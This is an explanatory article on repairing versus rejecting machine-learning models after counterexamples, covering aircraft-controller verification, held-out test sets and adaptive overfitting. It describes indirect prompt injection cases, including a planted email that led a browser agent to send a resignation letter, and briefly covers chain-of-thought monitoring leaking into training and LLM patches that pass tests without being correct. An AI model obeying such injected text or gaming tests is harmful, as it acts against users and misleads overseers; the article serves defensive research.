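# Using counterexamples to repair models rather than only to reject them

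## What a counterexample is and what can be done with it

A counterexample is a concrete input or situation on which a model violates a stated requirement. In mathematics, a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Engineers use the word in much the same way, since one failure disproves the claim that a program or machine-learning model behaves properly on every input it will receive. The failure is a reason to distrust the model, but it also gives the developer information about what is wrong, which can be used to improve the next version.

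The choice between repairing a model and rejecting it is hardest with neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Because nobody writes out the behaviour rule by rule, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct when a network fails, and the developer has to change the weights indirectly or build another network.

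### An aircraft controller and a chatbot

ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, is a small and well-studied case. One version replaces a large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's bearing and heading, and the two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

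*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out ten requirements for these networks and checked whether the networks met them. Researchers still use the requirements as a benchmark, for example in *UR4NNV* (2024). One requirement, property 8, covers cases where two aircraft have plenty of vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left". The other aircraft is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading and up to 60,760 feet away, and both fly at between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. Throughout this region, the network must output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. *Reluplex* found an input in the region for which the network output neither of these, disagreeing with the lookup table.

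The requirement is the specification: a statement of what the model must do, precise enough that anyone can recognise a violation. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give a formal version. A property is a pair, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in *X* produces an output in *Y*, and a counterexample is any input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. It helps to turn this yes-or-no condition into a number. For property 8 one can take the scores and compute

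*f* = min(weak right, strong left, strong right) − min(clear of conflict, weak left),

which is zero or more exactly when one of the two permitted advisories has the lowest score. A counterexample is then an input in the region that makes *f* negative. To prove the network safe is to show that *f* never drops below zero anywhere in the region, which is a much bigger job, since the region contains infinitely many points.

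A verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The program that Katz and colleagues built is a verifier, given enough time. It took about eleven hours to find the counterexample to property 8. On property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, it reached its time limit without an answer. A falsifier can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, and it is usually much faster. The falsifier in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021), which works from random samples of the inputs, found violations of both properties.

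A chatbot that reads web pages can fail in a way that nobody knows how to describe as a region of numbers. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They found that instructions on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see those instructions, and they named the attack indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it in terms of authority, and that definition converts easily into a specification: text that a model encounters during a user's task must not direct the model's behaviour if its source has no authority to do so.

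One can usually tell when a model has broken that rule, for instance because it has sent an email that nobody asked for. The possible inputs are harder to cover, because they include every page and message that anyone might write. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions already planted on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

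For failures of this kind, developers rely on red-teaming, a deliberate search by people or models for inputs that make a model fail. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the red team is a language model. It proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the browser agent would react, and revises the attack. One resulting attack was an email planted in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. Even a capable red team is still only a falsifier, so its failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists.

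A counterexample shows a mismatch between model and specification, and either can be at fault. Property 2 in the aircraft set concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Only the requirement, perhaps, needed repair, so it is worth checking the specification before changing the model.

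### Some vocabulary from machine learning

The responses to a real failure differ mainly in what the developer trains on, so a few standard terms are needed first.

The training set contains the examples that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. For the aircraft networks, these examples are situations paired with their scores from the lookup table.

The developer uses a separate set of examples, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the length of training. The model never trains on these examples, but the developer's choices come to depend on them.

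The test set is used only at the end, to estimate how the finished model performs on cases that played no part in making it.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Because it starts from the existing weights, it takes far less computation than training from scratch, and the model usually keeps much of its earlier ability.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. The model produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises it, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 4.5 this way, by placing prompt injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model when it identified them and refused to comply.

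A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does well on them but noticeably worse on new examples from the same source. The usual sign is a gap between the training and test scores.

### Repair, revise or reject

Suppose, then, that the failure is real and the specification is right.

In direct repair, the developer trains the model on the counterexamples or uses them to constrain it. For the aircraft network, the developer can find the correct scores for the failing input in the lookup table, add the input and scores to the training set, and train again. Alternatively, the developer can require any new set of weights to produce the correct advisory at that input. For the chatbot, the developer pairs the web page and its hidden instruction with the behaviour the user wanted, perhaps a plain summary of the page, and fine-tunes on the pair. Training on inputs that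 an attacker has built to cause failure is called adversarial training.

In independent revision, the developer also responds to the failure, but changes the training method or the data without using the failing cases. The developer of the aircraft network might conclude that 50 units per layer are too few to reproduce the table and train a larger network on the old data, or might sample the whole table more densely. The developer of the chatbot might decide that the model does not reliably distinguish whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's research on this problem, called Instruction Hierarchy, aims to produce models that distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. A laboratory that adopted such a method after an injection, but never trained on that injection, would be revising independently. The old failure affects the new model only through the developer's diagnosis, which may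 be wrong.

A developer who rejects a failed model discards it and replaces it with another candidate. The developer of the aircraft network deletes it, trains a new one from different random starting weights and runs the verifier again. A chatbot developer withholds the version that obeyed the web page and goes back to an earlier stage of training, or picks another version that was trained in parallel. Developers do not have to use any information about the failure to get the new candidate. They are relying on the process that produced a bad model to produce good ones too.

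Developers often mix these within a single update. OpenAI used direct repair when it trained a new version of its browser agent on attacks of the kind that produced the resignation letter, giving priority to those that still worked. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards, none of which changes the model's weights. Mixing the methods makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement came from training. When Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 by itself and 1.4 per cent against the same model with improved safeguards. Someone who saw only the lower figure could wrongly attribute the safeguards' effect to training.

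Direct repair can also be hard to distinguish from independent revision. Training on Anthropic's simulated pages was direct repair if the pages included attacks that had succeeded against an earlier model, but closer to independent revision if engineers wrote every page from scratch. But engineers who have just read a successful attack may well unintentionally write new examples that resemble it.

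### Where the two attitudes come from

The practice of building on counterexamples comes largely from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) let a programmer leave holes in a program for a solver to fill. A verifier checks each attempt and, if it is wrong, returns an input that shows the error. The solver's next attempt must handle that input and all the earlier ones correctly. This method, called counterexample-guided synthesis, combines two of the responses above because it rejects the failed candidate but keeps the counterexample.

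Statistical testing, by contrast, treats a failure as just one observation. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) contrasts formal synthesis with conventional machine learning. Formal synthesis seeks a program that satisfies its specification exactly, and the procedure that supplies the examples is part of the design. Conventional machine learning typically draws its examples independently from a probability distribution, has no formal specification and tolerates some errors. Under these conditions, if a tester draws *n* cases at random and the model fails on *k* of them, *k*/*n* estimates how often it will fail in use, and no individual failure has special importance.

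In certification, counterexamples count against a finished product when someone decides whether it is good enough to release. Language model testing has adopted much of this approach. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, its public account of a model's testing, for Claude Opus 5. One test made ten injection attempts in each of 129 browser environments. With the extra safeguards off and extended reasoning on, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the environments, compared with 81 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison is informative because none of the environments had appeared in training. But the system card also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist those attacks and still fail against new ones.

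A developer who repairs a neural network draws on both traditions and wants to use the same counterexample to improve the model and to help judge it. This raises three questions.

The repair loop is the repeated cycle of finding counterexamples, changing the model and searching again. It may not converge, meaning it may never reach a model on which the search finds no counterexamples. Changing the weights to correct one aircraft advisory can also alter the advisories in other situations, so the next search may find a failure that did not exist before.

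Another risk is overfitting to counterexamples, where the repaired model handles the failures that were found but still fails on others with the same cause. For property 2 on one aircraft network, with inputs rounded to three decimal places, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts at least 23,547 violating points, while an ordinary verifier returns one. Those violations may be harmless, but a property that matters could also have many. Training on the one returned point might leave the others unfixed. Likewise, an agent that has learned to ignore the resignation email might still fall for the same trick in a calendar invitation.

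The last is loss of test value. If a later version of the agent handles the resignation email correctly after training on it, the agent may have learned to resist injections, or it may have learned only to handle this email. If the engineers read the email but kept it out of training, it is unclear how much the email is still worth as a test.

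## Setting failures aside as test evidence before any repair

Before repairing a model, a developer should divide the newly found failures between the people who will repair it and a set of held-out failures, which stay out of training and serve only as tests. This must be done first because once a model has trained on a case, the case can no longer show how that model, or any later model built from it, handles an input it has not seen. Going back to the weights saved before the repair would make the case usable again, but it would also undo the repair, and the engineers would still remember what they had read.

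Textbooks give similar advice about test data in general. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault", and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that a test set is never again a true test set, in the strictest sense, once information from it has reached the person building the model.

Holding failures back leaves engineers with fewer examples to repair the model with and fewer clues about the cause. This is hardest to justify when a verifier can check every input, because a proof also covers failures that nobody has found. A chatbot developer has no such proof, so needs the held-back failures to test the repair.

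### Training, choosing and reading

Developers can use up a test case in three ways, which do different amounts of damage.

Training a model on a failure case weakens that case as test evidence more than any other use of it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained 16 image-benchmark networks on their own test data, and all of them scored 100 per cent. With normal training, the weakest scored 54 per cent. Passing a case after training on it is therefore very little evidence that the model has been fixed, though a model that still fails the case has clearly not been fixed.

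Using reserved cases to choose between models biases the test less than training on them does, because the weights never depend on the cases directly. But the developer still keeps the version that did best on those cases, and part of its lead is luck, so its score is too high. The developer can estimate the excess from the number of versions and the number of cases.

There is no such estimate when an engineer reads a case and then changes the method, because the bias depends on how the engineer uses the case. Suppose an engineer reads the resignation email from the browser-agent example and concludes that the model needs to learn whose instructions to follow. The email may then remain almost as good a test as a new one. If the engineer instead writes a safety instruction about emails that mention resigning, the effect is close to training on the email.

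Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that do this kind of work, writing training code and checking each new model against a validation set. The agents normally saw only a score. Their gains were mostly real, since fresh agents given a 32-token summary of the method (a token is a word or part of one) and no validation data could largely reproduce them. The researchers then gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10 per cent better than on data the agents had never seen. Few engineers set out to exploit their own test, so this is close to a worst case.

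### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a developer reserves 100 failures and tests 50 equally good revisions of the model on them. Each revision has a 50 per cent chance of passing any given case, so it will pass 50 cases on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. But the developer keeps the revision with the highest score.

The chance that one particular revision passes 61 or more cases is only 0.0176. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is much higher:

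1 − (1 − 0.0176)^50 ≈ 0.59.

The average best score comes out at about the same place. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

50 + 2.25 × 5 ≈ 61.

The developer would therefore report, on average, a pass rate of about 61 per cent for a model whose true pass rate is 50 per cent. On 100 fresh cases from the same source, the model would pass an average of 50.

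Testing more revisions inflates the best score further, but slowly, and 500 revisions would give a best score of about 65 percent. A larger reserve reduces the inflation a great deal. With 10,000 cases, the best of 50 revisions would score only about 51 percent. The calculation assumes that revisions pass and fail independently, but revisions of one model tend to pass and fail the same cases, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

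If selection is the only problem, the developer can fix it by choosing the best revision on one part of the reserve and scoring that revision on another part.

### When each revision depends on the last result

In the example above, the developer could have written all 50 revisions before testing any of them. Real developers use each test result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test data, and it can do much more harm than testing revisions written beforehand. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the error in the scores is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*) when the developer fixes *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* cases. A simple adaptive strategy can raise it to √(*k* / *n*).

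*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. Suppose a filter must label each of 100 reserved web pages as safe or unsafe. The attacker submits 500 lists of random labels, keeps the lists that get at least half the pages right, and then labels each page by a majority vote among them. The surviving lists are slightly better than chance on these pages, and the vote adds up their advantages. The best single list would score about 65 per cent, but the vote would score almost 90. On new pages, the vote would do no better than chance. A developer who keeps every small change that raised the score, and combines them all in one model, does something similar by accident.

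An ordinary workflow can produce the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, created 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by coin flip. They put half the points in a training set and half in a holdout set (reserved test data). Their simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can be right more than 50 per cent of the time on such data, yet this one scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set.

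Their remedy, the reusable holdout, places a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the reserved data. It works as follows.

1. The developer asks a question with a numerical answer, such as what share of cases a revision passes.
2. Thresholdout works out the answer on both the training set and the holdout set, and compares the two, with some random noise in the comparison.
3. If the answers are close, it returns the one from the training set. The developer learns that the revision has not overfitted and almost nothing else about the holdout set.
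4. If the answers are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with a little noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The program stores the best score so far and scores each new revision on the reserved cases. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old score again. A developer who gets a small lucky gain sees no change and cannot build on it. With a margin of two percentage points, the published score can rise only about 50 times, however many revisions the developer submits, which limits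 how much anyone can learn about the reserved cases. A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically from the statistical noise in each comparison. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the standard leaderboard's scores became strongly biased, while this version's scores stayed close to the true values.

Both guarantees assume that the reserved cases are independent random draws from the distribution the developer cares about, and that nobody looks at the cases except through the program. The Ladder also guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far, not for the scores of revisions that fell short.

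Few developers work under these conditions. The failures a red team finds are not a random sample, because the team went looking for them. Engineers also want to see what went wrong, and a program that returns only a single number gives them little help.

The guarantees also require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to use Thresholdout to answer 100 questions, fewer than ten of which will involve overfitting, and wants every answer to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem then requires about 14 million reserved cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 cases and looser settings. A developer who does the same loses the proven guarantee. For the Ladder, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed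 grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the error requires about eight times as many cases.

AI agents have recently made these methods more attractive, since an agent can test hundreds of revisions and work with terse feedback. After each submission, Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well as they did with full scores. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the researchers could guarantee the first model's score to within 2.4 points and the seventh improvement's to within 4.7. With 100 reserved failures, the same formula gives margins of 17 and 33 points, which are too wide to be much use.

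*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, REUSE, that allows slightly more feedback. An AI system proposes several changes in each round and learns only which of them, if any, the evaluator accepted. The evaluator requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on, to account for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current proposal. In 200-round experiments on a classification task, up to 20.7 per cent of the changes that competing methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE.

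A small reserve soon makes it hard to supply the stronger evidence. With eight proposals per round and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, a change in the first round would have to fix about ten reserved cases and break none. A change in round 50, after five accepted changes, would have to fix about 60. A developer with 100 held-out failures could make a few trustworthy decisions this way, but could not run a long search.

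### Why the old benchmarks held up

Machine learning researchers had tested thousands of models on the same few public datasets. Studies in 2019 found that this had done surprisingly little damage, although the theory suggests it should have caused serious problems for the field.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If the drop had come from overfitting through years of reuse, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old images. The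 best models instead lost less than the others, and the ranking hardly changed.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided that complication by looking at 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, used to score competitors throughout the contest, and a private part, used only for the final ranking. Any overfitting to the public part should show up as a lower private score. The gap was typically under one point, even among the top entries. Most of the exceptions were competitions with tiny test sets or splits that were not really random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

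The good results have a few likely explanations. Mania and colleagues found that two ImageNet models were typically both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, against the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. Chance affects the scores of similar models in similar ways, so picking the best of many inflates the score less. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers check only whether a new model clearly beats the last one, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces. When they ran 1,785 real Kaggle submissions through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed.

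Recent work on selection supports this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from picking the winner on validation data in about 60 per cent of the automated searches for training settings it examined. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the settings by test score. Choosing this way inflated the scores on every benchmark, by 0.2 points or less on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 on a small language task, but the inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. The rankings were almost unchanged when every model's settings were chosen on the test set, but when only one model's were, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A comparison between a heavily tuned repair and an alternative that has had no such tuning is likely to be unfair in the same way.

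Fregonara and colleagues used random search, in which earlier results do not influence later attempts, so we can learn little from their study about engineers who learn from each failure. A stable ranking also does not mean that the scores are right. It may be enough for choosing between two repairs, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it fails. A typical reserve of failures is much smaller than 10,000.

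A more basic problem with the public benchmarks is that models have now trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. So the reassuring results from 2019, which concern repeated selection, do not apply to a benchmark whose questions are in the training data.

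In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-engineering tasks, partly because of contamination, and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. Failures held out privately to test a repair can have the same defect. If one has a wrong expected answer, a good repair will look like a bad one, so somebody outside the repair team should check the cases before sealing them.

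### Which failures to hold back

How a developer divides the failures between repair and testing determines what kind of overfitting the held-out failures can reveal. For example, a developer might have a few hundred prompt injections that succeeded against a browser agent.

| Split | What the developer might reserve | Overfitting it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | One injection in three | Memorising individual cases | Near copies end up on both sides |
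| By kind of failure | Every injection that poses as an error message | Learning particular tricks | The reserved kind may have a different cause |
| By domain | Everything found in calendars | Learning to be careful only in familiar settings | Some settings are harder than others |
| By finder | Everything one red team found | Learning one searcher's habits | One team may simply be more skilled |

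Random splitting is the easiest method and gives the weakest test. If the batch contains 30 versions of the resignation email, about 20 will go into training, and passing the other ten will prove little. Deleting exact copies does not solve this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still point a model towards the right answer. One of the unusual competitions in Roelofs and colleagues' study had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it was effectively much smaller than it looked. A developer should therefore group related failures first and put each whole group on one side of the split.

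Splitting the failures by kind, with one kind of trick reserved for testing, is a harder test. If the repaired agent resists the tricks it trained on but falls for the reserved one, it has probably learned to resist each trick separately. But the reserved trick might also exploit a second fault, and the first repair may be fine. Someone has to examine the cause of the failure to determine which explanation is right.

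Splitting the failures by domain would show whether an agent that resists injections in email also resists them in calendars. Splitting by finder is useful when one program or team found most of the failures, because every finder relies on some methods more than others and a model can learn to resist only those. With either split, a lower score on the reserved failures may only mean that they are harder, as with Recht and colleagues' new images. The developer can check by repairing a second copy of the model with the two sets swapped. If each copy does well on the set it trained on and badly on the other, overfitting is the better explanation.

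When there are too few failures for several splits, splitting by kind is probably best, because a direct repair is most likely to go wrong by teaching the model the particular trick. With more failures, the developer can hold back several test sets and use a new one after each round of repair. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends this for repeated benchmark competitions, with each old test set becoming a validation set for the next round.

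A chatbot may also respond differently to the same input, so some reserved failures would pass on a second attempt without any repair. Before repairing the model, the developer should run it on the reserved failures several times and record the pass rate. Otherwise the developer will mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the repair.

### Reserves that leak into training

A developer can set evidence aside properly and still train on it by mistake. In some of the clearest recent examples, the evidence is a signal rather than a set of cases. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good, so they may try to keep it out of the procedure that assigns rewards.

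Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several occasions on which this separation failed. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward procedure in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes. For the older Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training. Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on the reasoning as evidence in its risk report. Still, anyone who had relied on that evidence would have trusted it too much.

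Fairly simple checks would probably have caught the largest error. Redwood Research suggests looking at about 100 random examples of exactly what the reward procedure receives. If 8 per cent of episodes contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples contains it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The auditor has to know that the reasoning should not be there, so a written list of reserved signals and a named person responsible for them matter as much as the audit. The earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it. For rare errors, it is better to use an automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

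Developers can apply the same habits to failures they have set aside as tests. For each case, they can record who has read it, which models the team has scored on it, and what feedback the people making the repair received. Before each training run, a program can search the training data for the reserved cases and close paraphrases of them. If it finds one, the developer should record that case as training data and stop counting it as a test.

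## Revising a model without training on the failure

In independent revision, somebody still has to tell the engineers that something went wrong. Each further detail they learn about the failure makes their job easier, but it also makes that case a weaker test of the revised model.

### How much to tell the engineers

Suppose a tester has found the resignation email from the browser-agent example, and a separate team will revise the agent. The tester can tell the team only that the agent failed, or can also share the kind of failure, the suspected cause, or the whole email.

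If the team learns only that the agent failed, the email remains almost as good a test as a new one, because a single pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit of information. But the team then knows little about what to fix and will probably use general measures, such as more data or longer training. The email also becomes a less reliable test if the team keeps submitting revisions and getting answers, which is the adaptive reuse described in the last section.

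If the team knows the kind of failure, for instance "a prompt injection in an email", the engineers can write hundreds of new injections and train on those. The original email will still test whether the agent resists an injection that nobody on the team has read. It will no longer test whether the team's methods protect against kinds of attack that the team has not thought of, which may have been the most valuable use of a surprising failure.

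A suspected cause might be that the agent treats inbox text as if the user had written it. This may be the most useful thing to tell the team, because a revision that removes the cause should also remove failures nobody has found yet. The email that exposed the failure remains a fair test of the revision as long as the diagnosis is general. If the diagnosis is wrong, the team wastes its effort, but the agent will probably still fail on the email, so the developer will find out.

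If the engineers have the whole email, they can change the sender or reword the instruction and see when the failure disappears, so they do not have to rely on the tester's diagnosis. But once they have the email, a later pass on it may be only weak evidence that the model is fixed.

Disclosing a failure mostly makes that case and its near copies less useful as tests. A developer with several groups of related failures can therefore examine one group and hold back the others for testing.

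### When the full case helps

The clearest evidence that engineers gain from seeing a counterexample comes from repairing computer proofs. Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. The programmer adds statements, including loop invariants, which are claims that must hold on every pass through a loop. Verus then tries to prove from these statements that the program meets its specification. When the proof fails, the programmer often gets only a short error message that gives little more than the kind of failure.

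*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes a program that computes the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one, given a list of prices. The program had a faulty invariant, which was that the best profit found so far is at least as large as the profit from any pair of days in the list. Verus reported that the invariant did not hold before the loop. The counterexample was the list 5, 3, 7. Before the loop starts, the best profit found so far is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. These numbers show that the invariant should cover only the days already processed.

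Sun and colleagues trained a language model to write counterexamples of this kind and tested whether the counterexamples helped other models. They collected 118 hard cases in which a proof attempt had failed. Three models received the program, the error message and either a written diagnosis or a counterexample. With counterexamples, the success rate rose from 31.4 to 39.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (nine more proofs), from 11.9 to 19.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 (nine more), and from 13.6 to 15.3 per cent for Qwen3-Coder (two more).

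This is close to a direct comparison between disclosing a suspected cause and disclosing the full case, but the model that wrote the best counterexamples, unlike the one that wrote the diagnoses, had also gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded it when its repairs succeeded. Without that extra training, counterexamples helped Claude repair only one more proof than the diagnoses did, so the quality of the counterexample probably matters more than the format. Nobody checked that the counterexamples were genuine, and Sun and colleagues warn that the model may sometimes invent an inaccurate one.

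*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks many of its counterexamples. A language model writes a query for a solver, and the solver finds concrete values that break the proof. If the fault is in a loop invariant, ExVerus inserts the values into the loop and runs Verus to confirm the failure. A repair "blocks" a counterexample if the same values no longer break the invariant.

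Yang and colleagues tried this on 187 proofs, each of which needed a change to exactly one invariant. Candidate repairs that blocked at least one counterexample passed verification in 158 of 245 cases (64 per cent), compared with 32 of 83 (39 per cent) for those that blocked none. This correlation may arise because better repairs do better on both measures, but blocking is at least a useful sign. It is still far from proving that a repair will pass. In a version of the experiment with a single counterexample per proof, 71 of the 243 repairs that blocked it failed verification, and a developer without a verifier who tested only on that counterexample would have accepted all 71.

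Counterexamples also help more reliably when they are checked and the repair strategy suits the error. Yang and colleagues tested ExVerus, a system that does both, on 146 proof tasks and compared it with a method that gave the model only the error message. When they gave five models unchecked counterexamples and asked for a direct fix, three did better than with the error message, but two did worse, one of them by 3.4 percentage points. ExVerus improved all five by between 2.7 and 11.6 points.

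Both studies are about repairing programs and their proofs, not trained models. A language model can change one line of a proof, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the result. An engineer who reads a chatbot's failure has no such line to change, and no verifier to reject a revision that handles only the case the engineer saw. Seeing the full case may therefore help less with a trained model, and the risk of overfitting is greater.

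### When the full case misleads

Most software is tested rather than proved correct, and the risk is well documented for such software. Automated program repair tools edit a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. The resulting patch overfits if it passes those tests but fails others that check the same requirements.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured how often this happens. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers produced the other mainly with a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, tried to repair the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then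 ran the patched programs on the other set. Every patch passed all the tests the tool had used, but the median patch passed only 75 per cent of the other set.

The repair tools did the most harm to programs that were nearly right. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break other behaviour as to fix it. The tools produced better patches when given more tests.

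Patches were much worse when the two sets of tests swapped roles, so that the tools worked with the generated ones. One assignment was to return the middle of three numbers. A student's program failed when given 2, 0 and 1, and GenProg fixed this by making the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six generated tests. But when given 6, 2 and 8, it returned 8, although the student's original had correctly returned 6.

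After each submission, the students learned how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not what the tests were, and they could submit as often as they liked. Their final programs also overfit, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. Some students may have stopped once they had full marks. Either way, hiding the tests did not make the score a reliable guide to whether the program was correct.

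Language models have the same problem. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied 449 reported problems in open-source Python software. For each one, a language model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the report, without seeing the project's own tests for the problem. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8 per cent) failed the project's tests. The model then revised the remaining 220, usually changing the patch and occasionally the test, and 22 more passed. Fourteen of these failed the project's tests, which raised the failure rate among all patches that passed their generated tests to 25.5 per cent. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0 to 35.9 per cent.

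The model had not seen the test when it wrote the patch, so the initial 21.8 per cent is not strictly overfitting. The same model wrote both the test and the patch, and it may have misread the report the same way both times. The 14 failures out of 22 are better evidence about revising against a known test, although these were also the harder problems.

Ahmed and colleagues then varied how much they told the model about the generated test. When they showed Claude the test and details of how the patch had failed it, 22 revised patches passed, of which eight were correct. When they told Claude only whether the patch had passed, 14 revised patches passed, of which six were correct. For GPT-4o, the same change reduced the passes from 22 to 16 and the correct patches from nine to five. Hiding the test reduced both false successes and real ones. The numbers are too small to show which policy is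 better, and both models are well behind those of late 2026.

Even when Claude saw the project's real tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed still broke something else that had worked before.

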